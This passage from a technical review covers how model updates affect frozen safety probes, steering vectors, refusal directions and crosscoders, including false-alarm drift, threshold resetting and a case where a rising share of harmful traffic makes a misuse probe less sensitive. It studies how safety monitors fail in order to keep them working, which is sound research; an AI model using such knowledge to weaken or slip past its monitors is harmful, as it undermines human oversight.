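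Later training stages may change the false-positive rate less than earlier ones. In the second phase, the four steps after supervised fine-tuning, two in OLMo-2 and two in the Tulu 3 version of Llama, changed the rate by factors of only 0.78 to 1.06. *The Base Case* provides some independent support. According to Shire and Kim, it found the same pattern in OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with a looser threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%.

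### The effect of a looser target

Shire and Kim repeated their tests with a target false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%. False alarms at least doubled in five of the 18 tests, compared with ten at the 1% target. In the Mistral chat update, false alarms again fell by at least half.

The ratio is smaller at a looser target partly because of the shape of a bell curve. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations multiplies a false-positive rate of 1% by about 15, but a rate of 5% by only about 7. The alarm set at 5% is still worse in practice, because it now flags 37% of benign prompts, compared with about 15% for the alarm set at 1%. On Mistral-7B, the ratio at 5% was 5.2, so the alarm flagged roughly a quarter of benign prompts.

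Some of the smaller increases at 1% are also hard to distinguish from noise. In the first phase, Shire and Kim set each threshold on 1,000 benign prompts. Only about ten of these reached the 1% threshold, so a different sample would have given a different threshold. For the seven updates tested with Aegis 2.0, one of the two datasets, they checked whether the frozen threshold missed its target by clearly more than it already had on the old model. It did for only two updates at 1%, Mistral and Gemma, but for six at 5%, where about fifty prompts reach the threshold. The "eight of nine" therefore includes several increases whose exact size is uncertain, although the 5% results suggest that most of the shifts are real.

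### Mean and spread account for most of the change

To explain these changes, Shire and Kim asked how much they could predict from just two numbers, the mean and spread of the benign scores. Their two-moment model takes each benign prompt's score x on the old model and moves it to

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and spread of the benign scores on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those on the new one. The predicted false-positive rate is the share of the moved scores that reach the old threshold.

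In the earlier example, μ₀ is 0, σ₀ is 1 and the threshold is 2.33. Suppose an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the spread to 1.5. A prompt now reaches the threshold if its old score was at least (2.33 − 0.5)/1.5, or 1.22, so 11% of benign prompts trigger the alarm. The higher mean alone would have caused 3.4% to trigger it, and the wider spread alone 6%.

Before computing any second-phase test scores, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction of how well the model would fit in 63 cases (the nine updates at seven layers each). The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases. A version of the model with only the shift was that close in 73%.

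Most of those cases are easy because the rate hardly moved. In the 22 cases where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close enough in 17 and the shift-only version in 9. The full model does well for one with only two numbers, but it misses almost a quarter of the cases an operator cares about. It also uses the new scores of the same benign prompts whose false-positive rate it calculates, so it can explain a change only after it happens.

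After the updates, the old probe direction still separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well as a new one, but the threshold was in the wrong place. When Shire and Kim refitted the probe on the new model, AUC rose by a median of only about 0.006 for the base-to-chat updates.

Their fine-tunes of Mistral-7B show how a small part of a large movement in activations can raise the false-positive rate. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average benign activation had moved by about 51 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of a typical dimension. It had moved only about 2 units along the probe's direction, towards the harmful side. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the average had moved by about 29 units, with almost no movement along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate rose to 21 times its target after the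 safety training and to 1.6 times its target after the general training. Training for more steps did not raise the false-positive rate further.

This agrees with the earlier suggestion that the content of the training data matters more to a safety probe than the amount of training. It rests on one model and a single training run per dataset, though. (A second safety dataset gave similar results, but some of its conversations contained the test prompts.)

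### Checking the alarm without new labels

An operator can check whether an update has changed the false-positive rate without labelling new data. The operator runs the benign prompts originally used to set the threshold through the updated model and counts how many of their scores cross it.

Shire and Kim built a check from the same two moments. It compares the share of a bell curve that lies above the threshold T after the update with the share before it:

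G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. The check averages G over five probes and raises a warning if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1.5, G is 0.11/0.01, or about 11.

They tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. For each combination, they calculated G on one set of benign prompts and measured the real false-positive rate on another. They counted a combination as damaged if the real rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

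| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated false-positive rate (G) | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The first row applies two of Duan's criteria. They were designed to detect a loss of ranking, so an operator who relied on them alone would have missed nearly all of these failures. Measuring how similar the two models are doesn't help much either. A standard similarity score between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet false alarms tripled.

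The method in the third row, counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold, is the most practical. It is about as accurate as the formula and doesn't assume a bell curve. The formula uses every stored score, though, which could matter to an operator with too few prompts to estimate a 1% rate reliably by counting.

The operator also has to rerun stored harmful prompts to see whether the probe still catches them, because none of the last three checks tests this.

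### Setting the threshold again

If the false-positive rate has changed, the easiest fix is to choose a new threshold and leave the probe as it is. For a 1% target and 1,000 stored benign prompts, the operator scores the prompts on the updated model and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. In the nine first-phase tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

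Those averages cover many random splits, but an operator gets only one. When ten prompts determine the threshold, the resulting rate typically varies by about a third from chance, so a target of 1% may well become 0.7% or 1.3%. With 5,000 prompts in total, the variation falls to about a seventh of the rate.

A new threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. On Mistral-7B, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79% with the old threshold, but with fifteen times as many false alarms. With the new threshold, it caught 35.1%. In most of the other tests, detection with the new threshold was close to its level before the update or above it.

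The operator must have access to the updated model's activations and must have kept the text of the prompts, because their old scores are useless on a new model. The stored prompts must be trustworthy, so nobody outside the operator's control should be able to change them. They must also come from the same population of requests for which the operator chose the threshold. *The Base Case* resets its threshold by matching the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs, and Shire and Kim report that this restored the rate only when the inputs came from that population.

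Recent traffic is a risky substitute for stored prompts because it contains an unknown share of harmful requests. Shire and Kim kept the threshold at the same rank in unlabelled traffic, so that if it was at the top 2% of scores before the update, it stayed there afterwards. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. If the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts filled the top of the ranking and pushed the threshold up, which made the alarm less sensitive. The false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the alarm caught at most 32% of harmful prompts.

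To recover lost AUC, Duan mapped the new model's activations back to the old model's. This kind of mapping did not reliably return the false-positive rate to its target, so an operator who uses it still has to check the threshold.

Security companies have the same problem whenever they retrain a detector. Cisco's *Consistent security model deployment with FPR calibration* describes a method that recalibrates a new detector before release, using its scores on benign inputs. The method covers the whole range of false-positive rates, because customers who block traffic automatically need a different threshold from those who only annotate logs. The paper deals with retrained detectors rather than frozen probes, but a provider that offers one probe to several customers would also have several thresholds to reset.

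### Probes in deployed products

Google is the clearest public example of a company using probes in a product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say their findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. In their experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations.

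They chose one threshold for each probe by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, since almost all real traffic is harmless. It counted 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question, since they considered occasional false alarms on those questions acceptable.

At a single threshold, the probe selected for further experiments had very different false-positive rates on different kinds of benign text. It flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of longer conversations about security. When an operator resets the threshold using a stored set of benign text, the result therefore depends on the mixture of these kinds in the set.

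A threshold can also fail without a model update. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for another probe using only short prompts. The probe flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of harmless prompts that were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Its score was based on the highest values anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high value.

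They also tested a system with two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes everything in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash this way gave fewer weighted errors than the probe alone. An update that shifted the scores could change this system's cost as well as its errors, because more or fewer prompts would go to the language model.

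Shire and Kim cite the Gemini paper as evidence that companies deploy probes, but they say that replacing the model under a frozen probe is their own assumption. None of this shows that Google has ever left an old probe and threshold running on a new version of Gemini. A company that refits its probes for every release would avoid the failure they measured, but would still have to choose a threshold for each new probe.

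## Steering vectors moved between base, chat and reasoning models

An operator can test a frozen probe by comparing its scores with known labels. To test a frozen steering vector, the operator adds it to the successor's activations and judges the text the successor generates. Since 2024, several groups have done this with vectors for formatting instructions, backtracking during reasoning and mathematics. Most of the vectors still had some effect in the successor, but the groups compared that effect with quite different baselines.

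### What a fair test needs

The effect of a moved vector means little without the effect of the target model's own vector. Suppose a base model's vector raises the share of replies in JSON, a data format, from 10% to 20% in the chat model. If the chat model's own vector also reaches 20%, the move cost nothing. If it reaches 60%, the moved vector kept only a fifth of the effect:

share kept = (score with moved vector − score with none) / (score with own vector − score with none)

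A test also needs to compare the moved vector with random vectors of the same length, because adding any large vector disturbs a model. Random vectors are almost unrelated to the concept, so if they change the behaviour as much as the moved vector does, the disturbance is the cause.

A moved vector may also need a different strength. Suppose the successor's own direction lies at 45° to the moved vector. A push of strength α then has a component of only 0.71α along the successor's direction. Raising the strength to 1.41α restores that component to α, but it also pushes the activation by α in a perpendicular direction, which may make the generated text worse. A vector that does nothing at its old strength may just be too weak for the new model, and finding out requires trying a range of strengths.

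### From chat models back to base models

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, computed steering vectors on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions. A frozen tool moves in the opposite direction, from a base model to its successor. They reasoned that a chat model might represent instructions more clearly than its base model does, because it has learned to follow them.

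Each vector came from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained an instruction, such as a request for JSON. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the difference between the two activations at the last token and rescaled it to length one, which gives a direction u. They then set the strength separately for each activation x:

c = z̄ − x·u

Here z̄ is the average component along u on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 12 and the current activation has a component of 5, the method adds 7u. A fixed strength would be too weak on some prompts and too strong on others.

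The test used 163 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case or in a given language. When the prompt contained the instruction, the base version of Gemma 2 2B followed it on 66 prompts (40.5%) with the chat model's vectors and 59 (36.2%) with its own, a difference of seven prompts. The 9-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain in this setting.

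When the prompt left out the instruction, the chat vectors improved both base models, and on the smaller one they again did better than the base model's own vectors. Stolfo and colleagues also took a conciseness vector from the 9-billion-parameter chat model and applied it to the base model, whose answers became shorter as they increased the vector's strength.

The experiments did not compare the moved vectors with random ones. This matters little for many of the tasks, because a random vector is unlikely to make a model answer in Urdu, for example. It matters more for instructions that a model can satisfy by accident, such as avoiding commas.

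The result also shows that a moved vector can outperform the target model's own. If a base model represents an instruction poorly, a vector computed on it will be poor as well. But an operator with a frozen vector wants to move it from the weaker model to the stronger one. Stolfo and colleagues' experiment supports this use only indirectly, by showing that the two models share enough of their coordinates for a vector to work in both.

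### A base-model direction that works only after reasoning training

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did move a vector from a base model to its successor. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of argument and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The models were Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it. The vector is a difference of means:

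1. The distilled model wrote 300 reasoning traces on problems from ten categories.
2. GPT-4o marked the places where the traces backtracked.
3. Ward and colleagues ran the traces through a model and recorded the residual stream at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each of those places.
4. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average over all the sentences they had sampled.

The average in the last step includes the backtracking cases, which shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction. If a fraction p of the cases backtrack, the vector is (1 − p) times the usual difference between the averages for cases with and without backtracking.

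A vector computed at the word "Wait" might encode little more than that word, so the activations are taken from eight to thirteen tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Activations there can only contain what leads up to the change of course. Vectors computed from them also steered better.

Ward and colleagues carried out the third step twice, once with the distilled model and once with the base model reading the same traces. They then added each of the two resulting vectors to both models. The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector caused any backtracking in the base model.

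The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. At equal strength, the base vector therefore shifts activations about three quarters as far along the distilled model's direction as the distilled model's own vector does, which was enough in this case.

This is the most carefully controlled of the transfers between models. Ward and colleagues used the target model's own vector as a reference and tried a range of strengths. They also compared the base model's backtracking vector with four controls: random noise, the average activation, an amplified copy of the current activation, and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking vector raised the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm" much more than any of the controls did. Noise alone also raised it noticeably, so without that comparison the vector's effect would have been overstated.

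Multiplying a steering vector by the matrix that turns the final activation into word scores shows which words the vector favours directly. The base vector from layer 10 hardly favoured "wait" or "but", so it does not merely promote those words. The later layers of the distilled model must therefore turn the vector into backtracking, while the later layers of the base model do not.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that tends to precede a change of course, and that distillation made this signal a trigger for backtracking. They suspect it is an abstract concept but have not identified it. The direction is only part of the mechanism, because it is active on many tokens where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. This makes the direction a poor probe for backtracking, although it is a good steering vector. They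 examined only one reasoning model and describe the result as an existence proof.

The vector is computed from the base model's activations, but the text and the labelled positions come from the distilled model's traces. Someone with only the base model would have needed another source of backtracking text to find the vector.

This vector does nothing in the base model but changes how the distilled model reasons, so a test on the base model alone would have missed its effect. Anyone who reuses a steering vector therefore can't rely on its behaviour before an update to predict its behaviour afterwards, even if the update preserves its direction.

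### Steering a base model towards a reasoning model

If reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, a base model should reason better when something else supplies the timing. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid of two models to test this. The work first appeared in October 2025, and the figures below come from the revised version. The method has three stages:

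1. They trained a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. With only 5 to 15 latents, each latent had to stand for a broad kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector in the base model. The base model read the reasoning model's solutions, and wherever the two models would have chosen different next tokens, training adjusted the vector to make the base model choose the reasoning model's token.
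3. To solve a new problem, both models ran side by side. Where they agreed on the next token, the hybrid wrote it. Where they disagreed, the SAE picked a kind of step, and the base model chose the token with the matching vector added. A small network set the strength.

The share of the gap recovered is (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base). Most of the successful pairs involved Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a family of models that researchers trained from Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning alone. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a selection of the pairs scored as follows:

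| Base model → reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → ORZ | reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → ORZ | reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → ORZ | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → DeepSeek | distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 13% |
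| Qwen2.5-14B → DeepSeek | distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DeepSeek | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ | both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering about 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four reinforcement-learning pairs. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, but their results give that figure only if QwQ, which had both kinds of training, is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%, and the two smallest recovered essentially nothing.

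The three pairs built on Qwen2.5-32B are the most directly comparable, because they share a base model and have nearly equal gaps of 35 to 37 points. The hybrid gained 21 points with the reinforcement-learning model and 5 with each of the other two.

Venhoff and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length made the hybrids worse than the unsteered base model. On the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter ORZ pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while random vectors recovered −28% and −13%. Steering towards a randomly chosen kind of step recovered 20% to 28%. Evidently, both the learned directions and the choice among them matter.

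The title nonetheless claims more than the hybrid can prove. The reasoning model runs throughout and helps the base model a lot by flagging every token on which the two would diverge. Training also fits the vectors to the reasoning model's tokens, so they do not purely reflect the base model's own knowledge. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a low recovery may mean only that the training failed to find good vectors. These limitations do not as easily explain the contrast between the two kinds of training, because every pair went through the same procedure.

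### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors. The study left all of a model's weights unchanged, added one vector to the residual stream after every layer and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The vectors raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 42.9, compared with 43.8 when all the weights were trained. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the average from 11.7 to 25.8, compared with 26.4 for full training.

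They then moved each set of vectors to related models with the same number of layers and dimensions. The table covers the moves between base and chat versions, and one harmful move from a mathematics version.

| Move | Recipient alone | With moved vectors | With own vectors | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base → chat | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat → base | 0.5 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 0.38 |
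| Qwen2.5-7B, base → chat | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat → base | 12.0 | 20.8 | 36.4 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics → chat | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base → chat, base model's prompt format | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base → chat, chat format | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat → base, base model's prompt format | 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0.28 |

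Steering vectors moved unchanged from base models to their chat versions kept between half and nearly all of their effect, as long as the prompt format stayed the same. These shares can mislead because they depend on how much the receiving model could improve. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B was already good at mathematics, so keeping 0.55 of the effect added just 1.7 points. Moving a vector from the chat model to the base model kept only 0.36 of the effect but added 8.7 points.

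The two Llama base-to-chat rows are more worrying for an operator. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors on the base model with a plain-text prompt, and these vectors also worked well in the chat model with that prompt. When the problems were put in a chat template instead, the gain disappeared. Vectors trained on the chat model itself, with the template, still added 14 points. An operator who tests a frozen vector on plain text, as Tsatsos did with probes, could therefore conclude that it works and then find it useless in deployment.

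Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The scores come from sampling, in which the model sometimes picks an unlikely next token. When the chat version of Llama always picked the most likely token, it scored 21.5 without any vectors, so changing this one setting gained about 10 of the 14 points that the vectors added. The base models started lower, but a score of 0.5 out of 100 suggests that a model is failing to produce a proper answer at all, and a vector may fix that without improving the mathematics.

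A simpler experiment supports this suspicion. Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

If the vectors at other layers also work partly by getting a model to begin an answer, that would explain why they depend on the template, since a chat template already does this. Nobody has tested this explanation. It would also help to compare the moved vectors with random ones, which the transfer experiment did not include.

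### One vector in three small reasoning models

Developers also train reasoning models further, so a vector computed on one reasoning model may need to work on the next. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for reflection in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, then subtracted it to make the model reconsider its reasoning less.

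Zhuang and colleagues started from an earlier method called SEAL, which splits a reasoning trace into paragraphs, labels those containing words such as "wait" or "verify" as reflection, and takes the difference between their average activation and that of the other paragraphs. They doubted these labels, so they took 541 labelled places and had the model continue ten times from just before each one. At 54% of the places, the reflection did not reappear in any of the ten continuations. They kept only the 36 places where it reappeared at least eight times, and also removed directions that encode the subject of the question.

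They then used the same vectors, at the same layer, in two other models of the same size. Accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows:

| Model | No steering | SEAL vector | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

The filtered vector produced gains of 15.4 and 8.6 points in the two new models, compared with 17.6 in the model it came from. Use of words that signal reflection fell by about half in Nemotron and by more than half in DeepScaleR, so the vector still had its intended effect.

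We can't tell what share of the effect survived, because Zhuang and colleagues did not compute vectors for the two new models. They also did not test random vectors on them. The move was probably easy, since both new models were made by further reinforcement learning on the model that supplied the vector.

The accuracy gains also depend on a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. A model that is still reflecting when it reaches the limit gets no credit. The source model's unsteered accuracy was only 18.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, so a tight limit clearly lowers accuracy. A vector that shortens reasoning should help under any tight limit, but the gain might shrink or vanish if the models had enough tokens to finish.

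### Refusal directions across post-training

Refusal is the behaviour that chat tuning most obviously adds, so a base model might be expected to have no direction for it. In fact, base models do refuse occasionally. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, counted replies with refusal phrases to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. The rate was 17.2% for the base version of Qwen3-8B, 6.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4% for Gemma-2-9B. (Matching phrases is a crude way to detect refusals, especially in base models, which may simply continue the prompt.)

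A base model's activations can differ between harmful and harmless prompts without that difference controlling refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traced the difference-of-means vector through the released OLMo checkpoints. The vector had a negligible effect on refusal in the base model, which rarely refused. It controlled refusal from supervised fine-tuning onwards, and its direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's through preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

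However, the vector had a much smaller effect on refusal at the supervised stage than at the later ones, even though its direction was almost the same. Comparing directions alone would not have revealed this difference. The checkpoints differ in data and objective as well as in order, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the increase.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Du and colleagues had already found in 2025 that post-training moves the refusal direction away from the base model's while leaving representations of knowledge in place. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the method of post-training matters too. They fine-tuned the three base models in three ways:

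- supervised fine-tuning on example replies
- supervised fine-tuning on replies that first explain why a request is safe or harmful
- ORPO, a form of preference tuning

Each fine-tuning method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three model families, the directions from plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from the reasoning version. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 over the later layers.

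ORPO used 11,179 safety prompts, whereas the other two methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. This difference in training data weakens the claim that the method alone changed the directions. But it doesn't explain why the reasoning version differed from the others, since that version used the same mix of prompts as plain supervised fine-tuning.

The layer where activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ most also depended on the fine-tuning method. In Llama and Qwen, the difference relative to the length of the activations peaked at a layer in the 20s under plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. Under the reasoning version, it rose slowly across layers without a sharp peak. A refusal vector fixed at one layer could therefore be applied at a poor layer in the fine-tuned model, as well as point in the wrong direction.

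Results from the OLMo checkpoints and from Nguyen and colleagues' models seem to conflict on how stable the refusal direction is, but the training started from different kinds of model. Each of Nguyen and colleagues' runs began from a base model that had not learned to refuse reliably, while OLMo's preference tuning and reinforcement learning began from a model that had. The first stage that teaches refusal may largely determine the direction, and later stages may then build on it. The probes for evaluation awareness in OLMo followed the same pattern.

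If this is right, a refusal vector fitted after supervised training should still roughly match the refusal direction in later versions of the model, but one fitted on the base model should not. Researchers have also transferred refusal directions between models by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's, which doesn't require the models to share coordinates.

### New timing or new machinery

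These experiments are consistent with two accounts of what fine-tuning does. It may teach a model when to use directions that already produce the behaviour, or it may build new mechanisms that happen to respond to directions the base model used for something else. Steering along the direction should produce the behaviour in the base model too if the first account is right, but only in the fine-tuned model if the second is.

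The evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, rather than giving it new ones. Venhoff and colleagues closed most of the gap between base and reasoning models by steering the base model, and Sinii and colleagues came close to matching full training without changing any of the model's weights. Fixed vectors can't encode much new computation. But the gains from choosing likelier tokens and better opening words suggest that some of what reinforcement learning taught these small models was simpler than either view implies.

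The evidence suggests that distillation adds new computation to a model. The best evidence comes from two studies of the same pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the base model that triggers backtracking only in the distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues recovered none of the gap between the two models on average, even with vectors trained specifically for the base model. The base model seems to have had the signal but not the later computation that acts on it. Refusal in OLMo looks similar, since the vector gained its influence only with supervised training.

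Both accounts can be true of the same model. Distillation may reuse an old signal to trigger a new response, which is roughly what Ward and colleagues mean by "repurposes". Distillation and reinforcement learning may also differ less than these results suggest. In the distilled Qwen models, recovery rose from zero at 1.5 billion parameters to nearly 20% at 14 and 32 billion, perhaps because larger base models already contain more of what the teacher demonstrates. Reinforcement-learning runs much longer than those used for the ORZ models might also produce new mechanisms.

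Which account is right matters for frozen vectors because new mechanisms in the fine-tuned model can change a vector's effect without changing its direction. In that case, a high cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is not enough to show that the old one still works, and the operator has to rerun the behavioural test in the deployed model's template at several strengths.

Recomputing a difference-of-means vector is usually better than reusing the old one. It takes a few hundred prompts and no training, and testing the old vector would require the new one for comparison anyway. Another option, for finding what the update changed, is to build a vector from the difference between the two models' activations. Replacing vectors trained by reinforcement learning takes far more work, so Sinii and colleagues suggest trying a related base model's vectors as a quick first attempt.

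## A crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 base and chat models

A frozen SAE has no latent for a concept that chat tuning added, so the concept ends up in the reconstruction error or spreads over latents labeled as something else. A second SAE trained on the chat model may have a latent for the added concept, but it will also have tens of thousands of others, and nothing in it shows which concepts the base model lacks. Matching latents between the two SAEs is unreliable because SAE training is partly random, and even two runs on the same model give somewhat different latents. Stage-wise diffing avoids this matching by fine-tuning the old SAE, but many latents then change for reasons unrelated to the model.

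A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once. The idea comes from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, October 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic. Since then, most of the public work on whether crosscoders can be trusted has used the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

### One activity per latent, two directions

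To train a crosscoder, a researcher runs the same text through the base model and the chat model and records the residual stream at the same layer of each. Every token then has two activation vectors, h_base and h_chat. The encoder reads both and computes one activity for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

The vectors e and the constant b_j come from training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent has two directions, one per model, and the decoder uses the same activities to reconstruct both activations:

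ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + c_chat

Training minimises the following loss:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty because it adds up the activities instead of counting how many latents are active. The constant μ sets the penalty's strength. Each activity is multiplied by the lengths of the latent's two directions. Without this weighting, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activity and doubling every direction.

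If a concept exists only in the chat model, the latent's base direction adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink it to zero. This works because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, a drop of 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, it would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and removing the base direction would lower it by only 0.005.

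### Sorting the latents

A latent's two lengths show which model it belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, turn them into a score between 0 and 1:

score_j = ½ × [(‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖) + 1]

| Length of base direction | Length of chat direction | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
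| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Base-only (0 to 0.1) |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | Shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | Chat-only (0.9 to 1) |

The cutoffs are a matter of choice. With these, a latent counts as chat-only even if its base direction is up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

### The first crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, and almost all the rest were shared. The base and chat directions were closely aligned in nearly all shared latents, but almost unrelated or even opposed in a few thousand. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

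Some of the base-only latents were active on conversations with an assistant unlike the one Claude was trained to be, such as a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who had swapped SAEs between base and chat models, soon published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, using 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from real chats. They found the same three groups of latents, with about 225 specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model.

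One chat-specific latent was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply. A base-specific latent seemed to be active as an assistant began to answer, and Kissane and colleagues wondered whether fine-tuning has to replace the base model's existing representation of an assistant. The shared latents were easier to interpret but less interesting. One was active at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

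The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Replacing the chat model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.45, a large increase, so it missed a good deal of what the models compute. Kissane and colleagues also trained it with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of Gemma's real chat template, because the template often broke the base model.

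### Two ways to invent a chat-only latent

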